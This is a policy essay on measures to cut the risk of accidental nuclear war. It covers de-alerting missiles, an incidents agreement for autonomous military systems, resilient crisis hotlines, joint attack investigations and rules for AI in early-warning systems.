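Lowering alert levels creates another danger because, in a crisis, each side might rush to make its missiles ready again, and one could be tempted to strike before the other had finished. The Obama administration gave this reason in 2010 for keeping its missiles on alert. Changing only the war plans would avoid this problem. But war plans are secret, so a rival could not verify the change, whereas inspectors could check whether warheads were on missiles.

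A rival's doubt about this change might even help, because an attacker could not be sure of finding the missiles in their silos if the United States could still launch them quickly. Meanwhile, the president would be under less pressure to launch them on a false warning. The United States could make the change without an agreement and would benefit even if Russia did not believe it. However, the change would not protect the United States from a Russian mistake.

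### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an agreement on autonomous military systems modelled on the 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. Governments would share information about the systems they deployed and notify each other when something went wrong. This would help a victim find out whether anyone had ordered an apparent attack. If an underwater drone strayed into a foreign harbour, for example, its owner could explain the malfunction before the other navy decided how to respond.

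Showing that an incident was an accident is especially hard when software caused it. A radar track shows where a drone went, but not whether a person steered it there. A government could therefore blame its software for a deliberate attack. Governments might also be reluctant to disclose how their systems work, because doing so could reveal military capabilities or help a rival make its systems more reliable. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime, and he thinks the 1972 agreement only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

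Negotiators could avoid part of the problem by regulating behaviour instead of autonomy. A rule about how close a drone may come to a warship can apply whether or not a person controls the drone, and the other navy can see when the rule is broken. The owner could remain responsible for any damage, so it would not escape the consequences by blaming the software. Repeated "accidents" would also make that excuse less believable.

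Sixty countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which Horowitz regards as a first step towards shared norms. Progress on limiting autonomous weapons has been slow. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), UN talks in November 2026 ended in a weak agreement that left open whether future rules would be binding, after opposition from countries including the United States and Russia. An incidents agreement might be easier to negotiate because it would not ban any weapon.

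### Crisis networks that survive an attack

Most hotlines connect only two governments, and nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs. The lines also depend on cables, satellites and ground stations that an attack could destroy. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has proposed a shared network called CATALINK, which it describes as a "resilient global communications system" for preventing conflicts from starting or escalating (website carrying Cortino, 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). The designs would be open to inspection, so governments would not have to trust equipment made by a rival.

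A network with several independent routes could survive an attack better than a single line. Suppose a message could take any of ten such routes, each with only a 30% chance of surviving. The chance that at least one survived would be 97%. But if every route relied on the same satellite or software, one failure could disable them all.

The network would be most useful after an accident or a limited attack, when leaders needed to explain what had happened or arrange a ceasefire. It could also help two victims of a false-flag attack compare what had happened to them. Like the existing hotlines, it would be too slow to help much during a large missile attack.

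Better equipment would help leaders who wanted to talk after other communications had failed, but it would not help when a government refuses to use the lines it already has, as China did in 2023. A shared network would also need strong protection against forged messages, since a false confession or threat could reach every nuclear-armed government at once. No nuclear-armed state is publicly known to have adopted CATALINK.

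### Evidence standards and joint investigations

Ahead of a crisis, a government could decide how certain it must be of an attacker's identity before using force. It could also promise to wait for an international investigation. These measures would lengthen the time between detecting an attack and punishing the suspected culprit. They fit the finding by Baliga and colleagues that a defender may deter attacks better by holding back when the evidence is ambiguous.

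In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation to investigate cyberattacks by states, and RAND researchers proposed an international consortium of experts to do similar work. In 2015 a UN group of government experts had agreed that states should substantiate accusations against one another, but did not specify how much evidence they needed.

International courts have sometimes judged the evidence, but only long afterwards. In 1987 a missile hit an American-flagged tanker, and in 1988 a mine damaged an American warship. Each time, the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms within four days. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had not proved Iran responsible for either incident. It called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

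A joint investigation can report within two months. On 26 March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. South Korea brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden, and recovered parts of a torpedo. After 55 days the investigators blamed North Korea, which denied involvement. South Korea responded with trade restrictions instead of an attack.

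Six months later North Korea shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. Someone who favours quick retaliation could argue that the mild response to the sinking encouraged this attack. South Korea's restraint also does not show that the investigation prevented a stronger response, because South Korea had other reasons to hold back, including the risk that North Korean artillery would hit Seoul. China and Russia did not accept the investigation's conclusion, so it did not settle the matter internationally.

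Attackers could exploit a promise to wait. A government that needed only a week to seize territory could finish long before a two-month investigation ended, and it could design its operation to leave too little evidence to identify it. A sensible standard of evidence would therefore apply to punishment but not to immediate defence. While investigators worked, the victim could still shoot down approaching aircraft, disconnect infected computers and move its forces out of danger. It could also require stronger evidence for irreversible actions.

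Governments can also block international bodies. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) that had blamed Syria for chemical attacks. OPCW members created a new team the following year. Its first report, on attacks in March 2017, appeared in April 2020. A body like this could inform a decision about sanctions or a delayed reprisal, but it would be too slow to inform one about missiles due to land within half an hour.

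### Rules for AI in warning systems

Governments could require warning software to show officers and leaders how uncertain its conclusions are. They could also require that the original sensor data remain visible and that there be a check that does not depend on the same software. These rules would improve the assessment and the president's briefing, which come before the decision.

SIPRI recommends training standards and cross-checks between several sources so that officers can challenge a computer's recommendation. These measures are especially important for neural networks, because people often cannot reconstruct how they find patterns in data. Messmer warns that officers might have neither the time nor the information to challenge such a system. She still sees a place for AI in early warning, so the rules would be meant to make its use safer.

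A percentage on the screen can mislead officers about how uncertain an alarm is. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software produces one false alarm every two years and officials put the chance of a real attack at one in 1,000 a year. Even if the software detected every attack, only about one alarm in 500 would be real. Yet its designers could truthfully say that it gave no false alarm in 99.999% of ten-minute periods. An officer who took this to mean that an alarm was 99.999% certain to be real would be disastrously wrong. The screen should therefore show how often similar alarms have been false, and officials should explain any judgement about the political situation separately.

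Additional checks could delay a real warning, and officers might not know what to do if the checks disagreed. Running the checks at the same time would reduce the delay. Commanders could agree in advance that disagreement would justify protective steps, such as moving the president to safety, but not a launch. Under a launch-on-warning plan, however, leaders might still feel they had no time to resolve the disagreement.

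A military could test its officers by adding realistic errors to exercises and counting how many they caught. It would have to keep the exercise data away from live warning screens to avoid repeating the false alarm of November 1979. Rivals could describe their tests to one another but would be unlikely to let foreign inspectors examine their software or to reveal its weaknesses.

### What can governments adopt alone?

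| Proposal | Adoption by late 2026 | Could a rival verify it? | Could one state act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control pledge | Most nuclear-armed states have made one | Hardly | Yes |
| Ending launch on warning | France and Britain do not rely on it; the United States and Russia keep the option | Changes to missiles, but not to secret plans | Yes |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | None | Notices and visible behaviour, but not the degree of autonomy | It could send notices, but could not require replies |
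| CATALINK | No known government users | Yes, by inspecting the equipment and testing messages | No |
| Attribution standard or joint body | Limited bodies exist, such as the one for chemical weapons | The body's work, but not a secret national standard | It could set its own standard |
| Rules for AI in warning | No known binding international rules | Only in part, because the systems are secret | Yes |

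Governments can act alone on the proposals that most directly affect their own decision time. The United States could remove launch on warning from its plans and tighten its rules for warning software without waiting for Russia or China. Secrecy would limit how much these changes reassured them, but the United States could still avoid its own mistakes. It would still need to talk to its rivals to find out whether they had taken similar precautions. Messmer recommends that all nuclear-armed states hold regular talks on strategic stability and explain how they expect to use AI, including in their nuclear systems.
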